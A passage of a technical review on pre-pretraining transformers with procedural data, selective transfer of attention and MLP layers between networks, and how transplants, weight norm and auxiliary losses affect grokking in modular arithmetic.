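The main models had 160 million weights and trained on web text for 10,000 steps. Pre-pretraining on crossing brackets worked best, and 500 steps of it lowered the final loss more than 500 extra steps on web text did. Nested brackets also helped. Copying did not help at any length, and random strings left the model worse off than no pre-pretraining, so the benefit depends on what the model trains on first. Too much training on a helpful bracket language also did harm.

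Hu and colleagues express the benefit as the reduction in training tokens needed to reach a certain loss. If the baseline needs 10,000 steps and another model needs 500 steps of brackets and 6,000 of text, the reduction is 1 − 6,500/10,000 = 35 per cent. They measured a reduction of 33 per cent for a model with 1 billion weights.

They also tested whether the model still used what it had learned from brackets. After the first phase, they pruned the attention heads down to a small set that could still predict brackets. After the training on English, they compared keeping only those heads with keeping the same number of random heads. The bracket heads remained crucial for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Because this ablation was done on a finished model, it does not test whether having the heads early sped up learning.

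### Keeping one type of layer

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues tested this with selective transfer. They trained small donor networks on artificial data, then copied either all the weights, only the attention layers, or only the MLPs into new networks, which they trained on a different task. The networks had two layers, four heads and a residual stream 16 numbers wide.

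In the recall task, the input lists 30 marker-value pairs, then repeats one marker. The network must give that marker's value, which an induction circuit can do. In reversed addition, the network adds two ten-digit numbers written with the last digit first, so that each carry moves in reading order. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over ten seeds. Without a donor, networks reached 11.3 per cent on recall and 76.4 per cent on reversed addition.

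| Donor's training data | Recall: all weights | Recall: attention only | Recall: MLPs only | Reversed addition: all weights | Reversed addition: attention only | Reversed addition: MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 71.7 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 | 44.6 | 54.4 | 71.2 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 | 34.9 | 42.1 | 74.4 |
| Nested brackets (4 types for recall, 16 for addition) | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 | 83.5 | 49.1 | 64.0 |
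| Cellular automaton | 10.5 | 11.6 | 8.7 | 91.1 | 75.5 | 70.5 |

Transferring only the copying donor's attention layers raised recall from 11.3 to 99.0 per cent, while the complete donor reached only 18.8 per cent. Because the complete donor had almost no advantage to recover, the recovery share of (99.0 − 11.3) / (18.8 − 11.3) = 1,169 per cent is meaningless here.

This result may also explain why copying failed for Hu and colleagues, who always transferred both the attention and MLP layers. Transferring the complete copying donor also lowered accuracy on short English stories, from 40.2 to 37.9 per cent. Transferring only its attention layers might have worked better.

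On reversed addition, transferring only the MLP layers worked better than transferring only the attention layers for every donor in the table except the cellular automaton. Shinnick and colleagues treat this task as an exception to the general advantage of attention. But every MLP-only average is below the 76.4 per cent that networks reached with no donor. The donors' MLPs did less harm than their attention layers, and there is no evidence that they helped.

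### Why keeping less of the donor can help

Shinnick and colleagues' explanation is that the attention layers learn something general, such as looking up a matching token, while the MLPs adapt to the details of the donor's task. Training must then undo this adaptation before the MLPs can do anything new, whereas random MLPs have no adaptation to undo.

However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of the MLPs, because the embeddings differed too. In the full transfer, the researchers gave every token the average of the donor's embeddings, so the network first had to learn to tell the tokens apart. In the attention-only transfer, the embeddings were initialised randomly, so the tokens differed from the start. Starting with identical embeddings may partly explain the copying donor's poor result, although the bracket donor reached 98.3 per cent under the same conditions.

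The bracket donor's failure with attention alone has a similar complication. These networks learn a vector for each position in the text, which heads use to attend by position. The full transfer included these vectors if the donor had trained on long enough sequences. The bracket donor had trained on sequences of 128 tokens, more than the 61 that recall requires, so its full transfer probably included the vectors and its attention-only transfer left them out. The attention-only transfer may have failed because it lacked the position vectors, the MLPs or both. Transferring the attention layers together with the position vectors would separate these possibilities.

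Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*. They used a transformer with about 44 million weights that reads molecules written as text. They froze the donor's embeddings at random values during the artificial phase, so the donor could not store anything useful there, and the model's rotary position encoding has no trained vectors to lose in the transfer. The main test was to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, using about 4,000 labelled examples.

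When the donor was trained on nested brackets, crossing brackets or reversing a sequence, transferring only the attention layers worked at least as well as transferring the whole model. Transferring only the MLP layers lost most of the benefit and sometimes did harm. This supports the original explanation, since the embeddings can't explain the difference.

Varying the length of the donor's training provides further support. With 128 types of nested bracket, transferring a complete donor trained for 6,000 steps reduced the error by 9.6 per cent compared with a random start, but transferring one trained for 24,000 steps increased it by 13.3 per cent. By then the donor had solved the bracket task almost perfectly. When Friedemann and colleagues transferred only the attention layers, the bracket donors kept their benefit even at the longest training times. The reversal donor still eventually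 lost its advantage, so overtraining also affects attention to some extent.

One donor was trained on text descriptions of random graphs to predict the shortest distance from a marked node to every other node. Transferring the whole donor helped, but neither its attention layers nor its MLP layers alone matched the full transfer. The attention layers may find neighbouring nodes while the MLP layers add up distances, in which case each would be of little use without the other. Selective transfer cannot locate an ability that is spread across both layer types in this way. The cellular-automaton donor gave no significant benefit, whether transferred whole or in part.

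Friedemann and colleagues trained each donor only once and varied the seed only in the final stage, so their error bars leave out any variation between donors. They compared layer types in networks that went straight from artificial data to the labelled molecules. When they added a stage of training on 250,000 unlabelled molecules in between, the complete reversal donor still reduced the error by 4.8 per cent, but they did not repeat the comparison.

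### A hybrid from two donors

If different donors carry useful structure in different layers, a network might benefit from receiving layers from more than one donor. Shinnick and colleagues combined the attention layers of the duplicate-removal donor with the MLPs of the cellular-automaton donor, then trained this hybrid separately on each of four tasks.

| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting | Average |
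|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 57.4 |
| Duplicate removal, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 | 80.6 |
| Cellular automaton, all weights | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 76.9 | 62.0 |
| Cellular automaton, MLPs only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 54.9 |
| Hybrid | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 | 89.3 |

The hybrid has the best average, about 9 points above the attention layers alone. Reversed addition accounts for 7 of those points. On that task, the second donor's MLPs raised accuracy from 54.4 to 82.9 per cent, too large a change to attribute to chance. But 82.9 per cent is not clearly better than the accuracy from a random start, which had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. The MLPs seem to have reversed the harm done by the first donor's attention layers, but it is less clear that they also transferred a skill. Testing a hybrid with shuffled MLPs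 would show whether the improvement depends on what the second donor learned.

### Code and natural language

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, extended selective transfer to a 12-layer model, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They found that the more useful layer type depends on what the recipient learns:

- On Java code without comments, attention layers alone gave the largest gain.
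- On Wikipedia articles and web text, MLPs alone did best.
- On code with comments and on mathematics problems phrased in words, the complete donor did best overall.

The model needed 55 per cent of the web text to match the baseline's perplexity with a complete donor, and 42 per cent with only the donor's MLPs.

The result for language is puzzling because artificial data contains no facts for the MLPs to store. Jiang and colleagues leave the question open. One possibility is that the MLPs supply a constant vector, like the one the first MLP supplied to later heads in the induction-circuit graft.

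They also tested larger models, with donors that had learned to merge two sequences and remove duplicates. At 1.3 billion weights, pre-pretraining lowered perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code, so the overall benefit exists at that size. These experiments did not compare attention layers with MLPs, so the evidence for the contrast between code and language comes only from the smaller model.

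### Shuffled weights, noise and forced sharpening

A donor might help only because its weights have a convenient size. To test this, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of their best donor for each task, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. Separately, they added random noise to the weights. The fifth column gives the share of the donor's gain over a random start that remained after shuffling.

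| Task | Random start | Intact donor | Shuffled donor | Gain surviving shuffling | Donor with strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3% | 98.9% | 17.2% | 7% | 32.9% |
| Addition | 59.1% | 87.8% | 61.0% | 7% | 56.4% |
| Reversed addition | 76.4% | 90.1% | 82.9% | 47% | 83.6% |
| Sorting | 82.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 72% | 37.9% |
| Predicting a word in a short story | 40.2% | 41.6% | 41.1% | 64% | 40.2% |

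Almost the whole gain on recall and addition depends on how the weights are arranged, but most of the gain on sorting and language remains when the weights are shuffled, so the size of the weights may explain much of the benefit on those two tasks. The language figure is imprecise because the gain was only 1.4 points. Results for reversed addition varied too much between seeds to support a conclusion.

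The noise test is harder to interpret. Strong noise lowered sorting accuracy to 37.9 per cent, far below the accuracy of about 82.7 per cent from a random start. Losing the donor's structure should at worst return the network to that level, so the noise must also harm the network in some other way, perhaps by making the weights too large.

These controls test only some of the conclusions drawn from selective transfer. The recall donor in this test supplied only attention layers, so the control supports the claim that attention layers carry something specific for recall. The other algorithmic donors were complete, and none of the tests shuffled an MLP-only graft. Jiang and colleagues ran their weight controls only on the small algorithmic models. The benefit of MLPs for natural language could therefore come partly from the size of their weights.

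Jiang and colleagues also tested whether pre-pretraining simply makes attention sharper. They measured sharpness by entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the attention a head pays to position i. After training on recall, five of the eight heads in a network with a stack donor had an entropy near 0.8, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about two positions. The other three were near 3.0, or about 20 positions. Grafting only the three sharpest heads worked as well as grafting them all, while the three least sharp gave no benefit.

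They then trained a network without a donor and added a penalty that pushed three of its heads towards an entropy of 0.8. It did much worse than networks with the donor's heads. This makes generic sharpening an unlikely explanation, since a head can attend sharply to the wrong position. The success of the three sharpest heads is weaker evidence, because the researchers identified them only after training on recall, when useful heads would be sharp anyway.

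A still better control is a donor that has trained equally long on almost the same data but learned a different computation. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, compared the stack with a queue, which received identical inputs but where "pop" removes the oldest token instead of the newest. After training on web text, models with the stack donor were better than models without a donor at answering questions that require several linked facts, and models with the queue donor did worse. Both donors had been trained, so the difference must come from what they learned. However, each donor was transferred whole, so the result does not show which layers mattered.

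### When the baseline starts badly

All these comparisons assume that the baseline was well initialised. Stern and colleagues tested this by repeating an earlier experiment with a 400-million-parameter model. They pre-pretrained the model on 164 million tokens from a neural cellular automaton, whose update rule is a small random network, and then trained it on about 9 billion tokens of web text. With the original set-up, which drew the initial embeddings with a standard deviation of 1, pre-pretraining lowered perplexity by 5.4 per cent. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.02 lowered the baseline's perplexity by 9.0 per cent without any artificial data, and pre-pretraining then made no visible difference.

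With the original baseline's perplexity scaled to 100, pre-pretraining lowers it to 94.6 and smaller embeddings lower it to 91.0. Smaller embeddings may help because large ones dominate the residual stream, so the layers' additions have little effect early in training. Transplanting donor layers that have already adapted to large embeddings would avoid this delay.

Shuffling the donor's weights cannot rule out such an explanation. It would destroy an adaptation to large embeddings just as it would destroy something learned about language, and the gain would disappear in either case. The control shows that the arrangement of the weights matters, but testing whether it would still matter in a recipient with a better initialisation requires repeating the graft with several initialisations.

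Stern and colleagues did this for complete donors, using a 336-million-weight model and three initialisations. With 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, both crossing brackets and the cellular automaton still beat the best baseline. At 1 billion tokens, the gain was within the variation between seeds under the best initialisation, which scales each matrix according to its dimensions. The gain persisted under the other two initialisations, but every model did worse with them.

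The objection therefore applies most strongly to small gains on large amounts of text. The jump in recall from 11.3 to 99.0 per cent is less likely to be due to scale, though nobody has repeated it with other initialisations. The 1.3-billion-weight result is harder to judge, because Jiang and colleagues found a 5 per cent gain after 6.6 billion tokens of web text, well beyond the point where Stern and colleagues' gain vanished, but used a different kind of artificial data. Stern and colleagues also did not compare attention layers with MLPs, so a better initialisation could change which helps more.

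They also raise doubt about whether anything from the first phase survives. When training switched from artificial data to text, the models' predictions on the artificial data immediately began to get worse. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' evidence that bracket heads remain in use, but both findings may be right, because a head that learned to find an open bracket could go on doing similar work in sentences after the model has forgotten how to predict brackets.

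### Gains that change with the seed

Hu and colleagues reported a 33 per cent saving at 1 billion weights from a single run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the bracket experiments in six European languages, with three model sizes, two tokenizers and three seeds. For their smallest models, they report whether pre-pretraining helped in all three runs, in some or in none. The last row of the table shows the results expected if each run were a coin flip.

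| Tokenizer | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (24 set-ups) | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma (24 set-ups) | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Coin flips (24 set-ups) | 3 | 18 | 3 |

The benefit is too consistent to be chance with the Llama tokenizer, but the results with the Gemma tokenizer are close to random. Gains were most reliable in English, where seven of the eight set-ups improved in all three runs. The tokenizer may matter because the researchers wrote each type of bracket as a number, which Gemma's tokenizer splits into digits. A donor then has to combine several tokens to identify each bracket and may learn something different.

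Riazhskykh and colleagues transferred complete donors, but their results also matter for selective transfer. If the gain from a complete donor can change sign with the seed, one run that transfers only the attention layers and one that transfers only the MLP layers are not enough to tell which layers are more useful.

Average loss may also be the wrong measure. In the 2026 stack experiments, Shinnick and colleagues found gains of up to 3.9 points (on a 100-point scale) on questions with linked facts, although the models predicted ordinary text no better than the baseline. The stack phase helped most when it came before any text, less when it came partway through, and not at all when it came after. This fits the claim that having a part early speeds later learning. Repeating the schedule with only the attention layers or only the MLPs from the stack phase would show which part has to come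 first.

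## Transplants in networks that generalise late (grokking)

A successful transplant from a donor trained on text rarely shows which piece of knowledge helped, because nobody can list everything the donor has learned. Small networks trained on arithmetic largely avoid this problem, because researchers know in detail how they solve the task. Many of these networks also show grokking, meaning that they generalise long after fitting their training data. Experimenters can try to shorten or lengthen this delay with transplants.

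### Adding numbers on a circle

The usual task is modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 30 per cent of the 9,409 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. Such a network memorises its training pairs within a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then performs at chance on the test pairs for thousands more. In ten ordinary runs, test accuracy reached 95 per cent after a median of 19,950 epochs. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), networks that train on a larger share of the pairs generalise without this delay.

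Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how the trained network adds. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. The embedding places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, by storing the cosine and sine of its angle. The later layers then add the two numbers' angles.

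Take 5 + 4 modulo 7. The seven numbers lie 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. The network gets there by multiplying the stored values:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

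These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees. The output matrix then gives each candidate answer c a score that is highest where c matches the summed angle. With p for the modulus, the score is a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

over several frequencies k. At frequency 2, the numbers go round the circle twice.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
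| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter far more modulo 97, because at frequency 1 the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Researchers call the mechanism a Fourier circuit, after Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves.

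A network can use the same trick for multiplication by putting the numbers in a different order, as Park, Kim and Kim (2024) explain in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁵. Both 3⁵ and the ordinary product, 12, leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. A network that places these numbers round the circle by exponent can therefore multiply by adding angles.

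### Why does generalisation take so long?

One explanation for the delay is that the network needs time to form the right representation, here the circles. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, argue that the final readout quickly adapts to the training examples while the layers below it improve slowly, and that the network generalises when they catch up. This is a claim about the order of learning, and observation alone supports it only weakly. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examines a signal of circuit formation that tends to appear before generalisation, and points out that memorisation also preceded generalisation in all 179 runs that grokked. Anything that changes while a network fits its training set will precede grokking. An earlier version of the paper had treated the signal's early appearance as evidence that it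 detected a circuit.

The main rival explanation concerns the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The norm rises while the network memorises, then falls because of weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives the delay from the time this shrinkage takes.

### Frozen parts from networks that have generalised

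If generalisation is delayed because the circles take time to form, a network that starts with them should generalise sooner or from fewer examples. Furuta and colleagues trained donors on addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 97 until they generalised. They then copied either the donor's embedding or its inner layers (attention and MLP) into a new network, froze the copied part, and trained the rest on another task for up to 300,000 steps. The table gives the smallest share of all pairs from which the recipient could generalise, between 30 and 90 per cent.

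| Task | No donor | Addition embedding | Addition inner layers | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication inner layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | never | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | never | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| (a + b)² | 30% | 30% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | never | never | never |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | never | 70% | never |

The results for the first two tasks fit the account of the circuit. The task 2a + b needs the numbers in the order used for addition, while ab + b equals (a + 1) × b and so needs the order used for multiplication. The inner layers add angles in both cases, which would explain why they transfer both ways. Furuta and colleagues also found that recipients could learn addition, subtraction and multiplication with frozen random embeddings. A frozen addition embedding is therefore worse for multiplication than a random one,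 probably because the few frequencies it keeps are the wrong ones for that task.

The failures are harder to interpret. Inner layers from a network that had learned subtraction did not help a new network learn it, even with 90 per cent of the pairs and the same random seed. Because the donor had used these layers to subtract, the failure is more likely due to the loss of co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found when they froze copied layers. Furuta and colleagues instead suggest that subtraction requires an unusually asymmetric algorithm. Lost co-adaptation could also explain the other entries marked "never".

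### An embedding from a weaker network

A donor network can be useful without having solved the task. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) first compared hand-chosen embeddings on addition modulo 113. A network given the sines and cosines of each number memorised and generalised at the same time. A network given a separate direction for each number generalised only after a long delay. Embeddings from one of OpenAI's text models did not remove the delay either, so general information about numbers was not enough.

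Their method, GrokTransfer, obtains a suitable embedding by training a small network on the same task until it generalises at least partly. The researchers multiply the small network's embedding table by a random matrix to fit the larger network's width, then train the table and the matrix along with the rest of the larger network. In one test, the donor was a three-layer feed-forward network, stopped at 30 per cent test accuracy, and the recipient was an eight-layer transformer. Training both took 74 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for training the transformer without the transplant.

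They also took embeddings from the weak network at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000. The better the weak network performed on the test pairs when its embedding was taken, the better the larger network eventually did. All eight embeddings had the same shape, so the benefit did not come merely from forcing the embedding through a narrow matrix, though their magnitudes may have differed.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method works in a simpler case. Each input has 80,000 numbers. The first two are each +1 or −1, and their product is the label (the XOR problem). The rest are noise of ±0.05. Trained on 400 examples, a network of 2,048 neurons fits them by epoch 5 and starts to generalise around epoch 80. A network with three neurons cannot exceed 75 per cent accuracy, because the problem requires one neuron for each of the four sign combinations.

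The next table shows how such a network can supply a perfect embedding. It leaves out the noise and lists what three trained neurons compute from the first two numbers.

| First two numbers | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| −1, −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1, 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In the small network, a nonlinear function then turns negative values into zero, so the first row becomes 0, 0, 0 and no neuron responds to it. GrokTransfer passes on the values from before that function, which still distinguish all four cases.

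The theorem states that a sufficiently wide network given this embedding classifies every training example correctly after one step of gradient descent. With n examples, its test error is at most exp(−Ω(log² n)), which shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. This holds with probability at least 1 − O(1/n²). The proof covers only the second stage and assumes that the weak network has found three of the four combinations and kept the noise small. Xu and colleagues observed this in experiments but did not prove it. The embedding also reduces 80,000 numbers to three, which removes most of the noise that the large network could have used to memorise the examples. The theorem does not separate this benefit from the benefit of having the right features.

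### Adding the inner layers

In *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, Jia (2026) tested how much the other parts of a donor add. The donor was a one-layer transformer that had learned a + b modulo 113, and the recipient had to learn 2a + b. Jia rescaled each transferred matrix to the norm of the random one it replaced, so the recipient could not benefit from a difference in norm. A run succeeded once the recipient held 90 per cent accuracy on validation pairs, and the averages count runs that never did so as 30,000 steps.

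| Donor parts | Successful seeds | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Inner layers | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embedding | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| Output matrix | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| Embedding and output matrix | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| Embedding and inner layers | 12 of 12 | 1,354 |
| Output matrix and inner layers | 12 of 12 | 1,158 |
| All | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

The inner layers didn't help on their own, but they more than halved the time when the recipient also had the donor's embedding or output matrix. Fittschen and colleagues' induction heads similarly depended on the donor's first layer. More surprisingly, the output matrix helped more than the embedding, probably because it already arranges the answers on circles, so the corrections passed back through it during training push the embedding towards the same frequencies. The full transplant needed about a quarter as many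 steps as training from scratch, including the donor's training.

In two-layer networks, only two of 12 seeds reached 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 steps when the transplant left out the embedding, whereas every complete transplant did, after 158 steps on average. But when training continued at full speed, accuracy fell from 98 per cent to a low of 19 per cent. The inner layers had evidently drifted, because putting back their earlier versions at that point raised accuracy to 66 per cent, while putting back the embedding and output matrix did not help.

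A complete transplant can also do worse than no transplant. Jia trained donors to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a and b, and recipients to compute a, then b, then the reverse of a. In one two-layer design, networks trained from scratch reached 98.5 per cent accuracy. Recipients given the donor's embedding and output matrix reached 86.0 per cent, and those given all of its weights reached 66.1 per cent. Widening the MLP raised accuracy with the complete transplant to 95.0 per cent. The smaller recipient seems to have had too little capacity to adapt the donor's inner layers.

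### The weight norm

Without the rescaling, the network with Jia's transplanted embedding took 18,033 steps to generalise instead of 4,221. It started with the same circles, but at the wrong size they shortened the delay much less. This is a problem for any account that explains the delay by representation alone.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small feed-forward networks to add modulo 59. Without intervention, the networks generalised when their weight norm had fallen to about 54.6. In other runs, the researchers rescaled all the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

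| Norm relative to 54.6 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median steps to generalise | 1,492 | 4,077 | 13,426 | 27,925 |

The time is roughly proportional to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is this multiple, so each increase of 0.15 in ρ should triple the time. The formula holds well up to about ρ = 1.25 and overestimates the delay beyond that. At 1.30, no run generalised in the first 20,000 steps, but most did by 30,000. The researchers had earlier concluded from the 20,000-step result that a high norm prevents generalisation.

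Rescaling the weights only once changed the time to generalise by no more than about 15 per cent, because training soon brought the norm back. The effect also depends on the architecture. Most language models contain normalisation steps, which rescale activations and so cancel much of the effect of larger weights. In a transformer with such steps, holding the norm of any one group of weights high at most doubled the time to generalise.

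A high norm could delay generalisation by slowing the formation of the circles, so the high norm and the missing representation may both be part of the same explanation. Truong and colleagues saw the frequencies emerge while the norm was falling, but did not intervene on the circuit. Grafting finished circles into networks with the norm held at several levels would help to separate the effects of the norm and the representation. If the delay still grew exponentially with the norm, the norm would have to be slowing something other than the formation of the embedding.

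### Chimeras: one network's norm, another's direction

Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, combined the norm of one network with the direction of another. Written as one long vector, a network's weights are

θ = r × u

where r is the norm and u is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction. A network with only two weights, 3 and 4, has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Giving it the norm of another network, say 13, makes the weights 7.8 and 10.4.

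The experiment used ten pairs of one-layer transformers for addition modulo 59 and ten for multiplication, with a different seed for every network. Truong took checkpoints from before the networks generalised, built the chimeras and continued training. Separately trained networks settle on different mixtures of frequencies, so the final mixture can be used to identify a network's circuit. The table shows how much more the final circuit resembled B's than A's. Negative values mean it was closer to A's.

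| Starting weights | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| A's direction, B's norm | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| B's direction, A's norm | +0.48 | +0.73 |
| Random direction, as far from A's as B's is | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In all 40 cases, the circuit matched the network that supplied the direction. With the random directions, it matched neither network more often than the other, so the effect did not come just from moving A's weights by a certain angle.

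Combining B's direction with A's norm means multiplying every weight in B's checkpoint by the same number, and that number is all A contributes. This is less of a transplant than Truong suggests by describing it as carrying a direction from one network into another. The result shows that a checkpoint from before generalisation already largely determines which circuit the network will end with, even after rescaling. This is good evidence that the circuit starts to form during the delay, but it doesn't show that part of B can work inside A.

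In a more direct test, Truong kept A's norm and moved the direction gradually from A's to B's. The final circuit switched abruptly from A's to B's. For addition, the switch came 24 to 30 per cent of the way along if A had a high norm, and 64 to 89 per cent if A had a low one. Truong concludes that a high norm makes a circuit easier to overwrite. However, the pairs were chosen to differ widely in norm, so a high-norm A was generally matched with a low-norm B, which was closer to generalising. Perhaps the more developed circuit prevails, whichever network it comes from. Testing pairs with similar norms would help to distinguish between these explanations.

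Swapping the norm moved the delay only about 30 per cent of the way from A's towards B's. This is compatible with the much larger effects that Truong and colleagues found, because a chimera receives its new norm once and training then changes it.

### Adding structure through an extra loss

Howe tried to supply the representation without a donor, by adding a loss term that encouraged similar internal vectors for pairs in the same group and different vectors for pairs in different groups. The true grouping put pairs with the same sum together, such as (1, 4) and (2, 3). A related but wrong grouping used the difference a − b, which requires the same circles but combines the angles differently. A third grouping was random, with groups of the same sizes. All runs had a limit of 50,000 epochs.

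| Extra loss | Runs that generalised | Median epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 19,950 |
| Same sum (three strengths) | 22 of 30 | 24,400 to 33,325 |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | 25,200 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | over 50,000 |
| None, with the norm copied from the same-sum runs | 0 of 15 | over 50,000 |

Howe concludes that the delay is, causally, "the time to form the right representational structure". The contrast between 22 of 30 and 0 of 20 is far too large for chance, so the content of the extra loss matters. But ordinary networks generalised every time, as the first row of the table shows, so the true structure did not make generalisation possible, and if anything made it less reliable. A network can satisfy the random groups only by memorising, an obstacle that an ordinary network never faces. The failure of the networks trained with random groups shows that a conflicting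 demand can block the circuit within the time allowed, but it does not explain why an ordinary network takes 20,000 epochs.

Speed is the better test of the claim, and the results are mixed. At its greatest strength, the same-sum loss made networks generalise a median of 1.25 times faster than ordinary runs with the same seed. The best run needed 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500, but two of the ten did not finish. The same-sum loss also raised the weight norm to two or three times its usual level. When Howe kept this loss but held the norm at 45, all ten networks generalised, a median of 8.6 times faster than the ordinary runs.

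The paper calls this a "standalone" method, but it still includes the extra loss. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) trained networks without that loss, holding the norm near 45, and they generalised just as fast. Howe therefore corrects the earlier emphasis and credits the speed at that norm to norm control alone. The extra loss mainly makes the result less sensitive to the choice of norm. Raising the norm by 10 slowed training 31-fold without the extra loss, but by only 22 per cent with it. These figures come from three seeds per norm.

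Other results in the second paper support a more modest version of the original claim:

- When the extra loss applied only to the first 2,000 epochs, all ten networks generalised, a median of 2.7 times faster than ordinary runs. Applying it from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 gave a speed-up of 2.1.
- When it grouped only swapped pairs, such as (3, 8) and (8, 3), all 15 networks generalised, again 2.7 times faster. Their norm peaked at 103, compared with about 57 in ordinary runs, so a lower norm cannot explain the gain.
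- When it grouped numbers of similar size, which the circles cannot easily express, only one network in 15 generalised.

Early structure can therefore speed up generalisation, although less than a well-chosen norm does. The evidence from swapped pairs would be stronger with a control that gave each number pair one random partner, to test whether the gain came from the symmetry of addition. The random groups used for comparison had about 29 members, which is a much stricter constraint than swapping, where each pair had at most one partner.

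### Beyond a task with a known solution

Several of these controls are possible only because researchers know the true structure of the solution. Howe could choose a wrong grouping that needs the right circles, and Truong could identify a network's circuit by its frequencies. For most abilities of language models, nobody could write down either the true structure or a closely related wrong one. Shinnick and colleagues' comparison of a stack with a queue is about the closest that work on text has come to such a control.

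The delay itself may not occur in other tasks either. Howe trained small transformers on artificial sentences with subject-verb agreement, and they generalised almost at once, so the extra loss had no delay to shorten, though it raised their peak accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent. Rescaling a transplanted matrix is worthwhile in other networks too, since it takes little computation and Jia's results show how misleading a transplant can be without it.

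*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to language, in which a model must combine two facts. To give the birth year of Barack's wife, it must first identify Michelle, then look up when she was born. The researchers used 40,000 invented facts to train transformers that reuse the same layers several times. The training data included no two-fact questions about 5 per cent of these facts. The models fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps, but learned to combine the held-out facts reliably only after about a million.

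During the delay, the models already answered combined questions about the other facts by first finding the linking person, and the long training gradually extended this method to the held-out facts. When He and colleagues added combined questions that used each held-out fact in both positions, the models reached the same solution within 300,000 steps. In this task, the delay seems to reflect a shortage of examples for particular facts more than the time needed to form a circuit.

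They then fine-tuned the finished models on 2,000 new facts, without combined questions about them, to test whether the circuit worked on new material. If the new fact came first in the chain, the models could often answer at once. If it came second, they found the right linking person but failed to retrieve the new fact about that person. The circuit was only partly reusable, even inside the network that had formed it.

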